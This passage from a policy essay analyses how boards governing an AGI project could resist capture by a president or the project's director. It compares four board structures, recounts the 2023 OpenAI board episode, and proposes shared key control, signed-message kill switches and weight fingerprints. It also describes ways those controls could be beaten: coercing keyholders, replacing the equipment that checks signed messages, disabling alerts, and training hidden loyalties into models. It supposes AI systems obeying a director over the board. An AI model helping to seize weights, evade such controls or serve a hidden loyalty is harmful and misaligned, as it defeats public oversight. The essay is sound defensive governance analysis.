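Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, similarly argues that the main limit on presidential control was always practical, because one person cannot follow what nearly three million employees are doing. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's preferences and produce a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered. He gave this lecture eight months before *Slaughter* strengthened the legal basis for presidential control. A similar system could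 also read the messages of an AGI project's testers and identify which testers are likely to object.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that data centres and model weights are easier to bring under one person's control than the skills of a human workforce. They also expect government AI systems to keep secrets by default, which would remove a common source of leaks about abuse. They do not think a more effective executive is bad in itself, because it could carry out policies that people voted for. But a board designed on the assumption that some employees will object or talk to Congress may have no such employees.

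### Four boards under the same attack

Suppose that a president wants to use a new model secretly and the board has refused. The president dismisses members, withholds money, revokes security clearances, issues a national-security order and finally sends agents to seize the data centre. Each of the following boards has seven members and needs five votes to approve anything:

- **A statutory commission.** The President appoints all seven with the Senate's consent. The project's computers belong to a federal department.
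- **A Fed-like hybrid.** The President appoints four members. Universities that own the computing sites choose the other three, and the board has its own income.
- **A chartered corporation.** Investors elect the directors. The company owns its data centres, some of them abroad.
- **A multinational body.** Seven governments appoint one member each, and half the computing is in the United States.

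The commission could lose all its members on the first day. The president would still lack approval to use the model, because the law would require five votes and the Senate would have to confirm replacements. But no members would be left to notice if the president used it anyway. A protected reserve of money would help only if some members remained to spend it. The guards and technicians would be federal employees, so the president might be able to take over the site with little more than a phone call to the department that runs it.

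The hybrid's lawyers could point out that the Supreme Court called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in a 2025 order, cited in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). But copying the Fed's structure probably wouldn't be enough. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reads *Cook* as a narrow ruling based on the tradition of independent monetary policy, and says it is unsettled how much executive power even the Fed may exercise while its members are protected from removal. The three members chosen by universities could also be challenged under the Appointments Clause. At best, the members might stay in office while they sued. Agents would have to enter a university's property to reach the computers, which would give the university a reason to go to court but would not keep the agents out.

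If the project were a corporation, the president could not dismiss its directors or cut an appropriation. But Bostrom points out that the government has great influence over private defence contractors. It is often their main customer, decides who gets a clearance, and can require them to put its orders first. He thinks investors in an AGI company could reasonably fear the equivalent of expropriation. His remedies include official pledges not to nationalise the company, data centres in several countries, and shareholders among the political elite who would lose money if the government seized it. The pledges seem the weakest remedy, because a later president could ignore an informal one. The company would at least have constitutional rights, which helped Anthropic in one of its two cases against the government. But the directors might agree to the president's request in return for a large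 contract.

The multinational body is the best protected against dismissal, since the president could replace only one member. Foreign members would keep their clearances from their own governments, though the president could bar them from the American sites. Withholding money would harm the project if the United States paid half the costs. The president might also withdraw from the treaty. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether he could. The partners could retaliate over the following months, since they would keep their own data centres and some of them make equipment that advanced chips require. However, Forethought expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than an American one and harder to keep secure.

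| Step | What could stop it | Who must act | How fast | Board that copes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A fixed five-vote rule, or several appointing bodies | Senators, by rejecting compliant replacements | The vote rule works at once | Multinational body |
| Withheld money | A reserve, or other sources of income | The board, then a court | A reserve buys up to two years | Corporation |
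| Revoked clearances | A rule that no approval counts unless every member has seen the evidence | The remaining members, by refusing to vote | The same day | Multinational body |
| Security order | Clear legal limits, or sites outside its reach | The board or company, by suing | Within four weeks in Anthropic's more successful case | Multinational body |
| Seizure of the data centre | Encrypted weights and a rapid shutdown | Technicians and keyholders | Minutes to hours | Multinational body, for its foreign sites only |

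None of the four could rely on its legal form to stop the seizure. The corporation and the multinational body do better mainly because they have people and equipment that the president does not control. For a purely American project, the commission with a statutory ban on unapproved training and use is still probably the most practical choice, but Congress would have to add technical safeguards and outside witnesses.

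### Court time and machine time

The Supreme Court ruled on Lisa Cook's case 308 days after her purported dismissal, and Rebecca Slaughter waited fifteen months. By 2025, developers were releasing much stronger models within months of each other. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 25 per cent on a very hard mathematics test, while o1, only months older, had scored 2 per cent. Rozenshtein reports that the computing power used to train AI systems has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, computing power would more than triple during a case as long as Cook's, so a board that won might return to a project whose latest model it had never examined.

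Copying a model takes far less time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second could move them in about 27 minutes. Even a judge who ruled on an emergency request the same afternoon would be too late. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open research question how injunctions can remain effective when AI lets the government act faster than courts do.

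A court can still decide who may vote, order a project to stop and punish officials who disobey. But the project would need a way to keep the weights in place until a judge could act.

### When the project's director is the threat

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit then controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Greg Brockman, who lost his post as board chairman, resigned from the company the same day.

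By Monday Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

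The employees' motives varied, since many thought the board had acted badly and a planned share sale would have made some of them rich. According to OpenAI, a law firm's later review found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the dismissal was wise, but much better evidence about who held power. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, yet within five days it lost to people who controlled the computers, the money and the workforce.

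A state could avoid part of this problem by owning the weights and computers, so that a dismissed director could not continue the project elsewhere. The board should also choose an interim successor in advance and publish its reasons for the dismissal, leaving out only technical secrets. If AI systems did most of the work, a director who controlled them would not need 700 signatures, and a board that controlled them would have less to fear from a walkout. The outcome might depend on whose instructions the systems were following when the board dismissed the director.

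The president may be a useful ally for the board. A director who ignores the board might still obey the president or the police, so a board completely cut off from the president could be helpless. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the president can stop a training run but not restart one seems sensible. In Bostrom's company, a director with enough thousand-vote shares could choose the board meant to supervise him. Members of a multinational board who lived in seven capitals might have to rely on the director's reports. If the president and the director work together, each can disable the other people who might have stopped them, and the board needs help from outside.

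### Sharing control of the weights

Forethought's coup paper recommends security that holds even against a project's most senior executives. Several people would have to approve any access to a model that lacks safeguards. The same rule could cover moving the weights or changing the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. Separate human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI systems could do all the work.

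The project could also take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, a short string of characters calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. If copies of the fingerprint were kept in several places, outsiders could later check that the model was still the one the board had approved. A fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty built in during training. To look for one, auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the model's internal workings, and probably AI tools nearly as good as the project's own. If one project is far ahead of the others, it may be the only organisation able to carry out its own audit.

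As with emergency overrides, usage logs and automatic alerts should go to people outside the project, including legislators from all the major parties. Alerts would be most useful where no human employee is left to object, but a leader would have an obvious reason to disable them first.

Shared control can extend to the data centres. Bostrom describes a system that lets them run only while they receive signed messages from a minimum number of countries. With nine countries and a minimum of four, any five could stop sending messages without effect, but six could shut the data centres down. An attacker could defeat an ordinary remote off switch by cutting its cable, but cutting off the signed messages would stop the computers. Forethought also proposes encrypting the weights so that six of nine founding members would have to agree before anyone could use them.

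The obvious objection is that whoever commands the site can force the keyholders to cooperate. If they all live in one country, the president's agents could find them within a day and threaten them with prison. The agents might not need the keys, because engineers could replace the equipment that checks the messages. Encryption also wouldn't protect a model that was already running when the agents arrived.

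The project could partly address this by having some keyholders live abroad, where the president's agents have no authority. A mandatory three-day delay between approval and transfer would give a threatened keyholder time to tell someone. Each extra person whose help the president needs might also refuse. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that some depend on other people's consent and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems plausible for opportunists, but it is less reassuring about someone who has planned a takeover and already put loyal engineers in place.

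Even after an AGI project had been captured, other organisations with comparable models could examine its systems for hidden loyalties and defend government networks against them. This is one reason Forethought advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. However, every additional holder of advanced AI is another target for thieves, and competing developers may skip safety tests to stay ahead. If a state decides on a single project anyway, it could place a copy of each approved model with an allied government or a closely supervised private laboratory. A copy in another federal department would add much less protection, because the same president would command both the project and the department.
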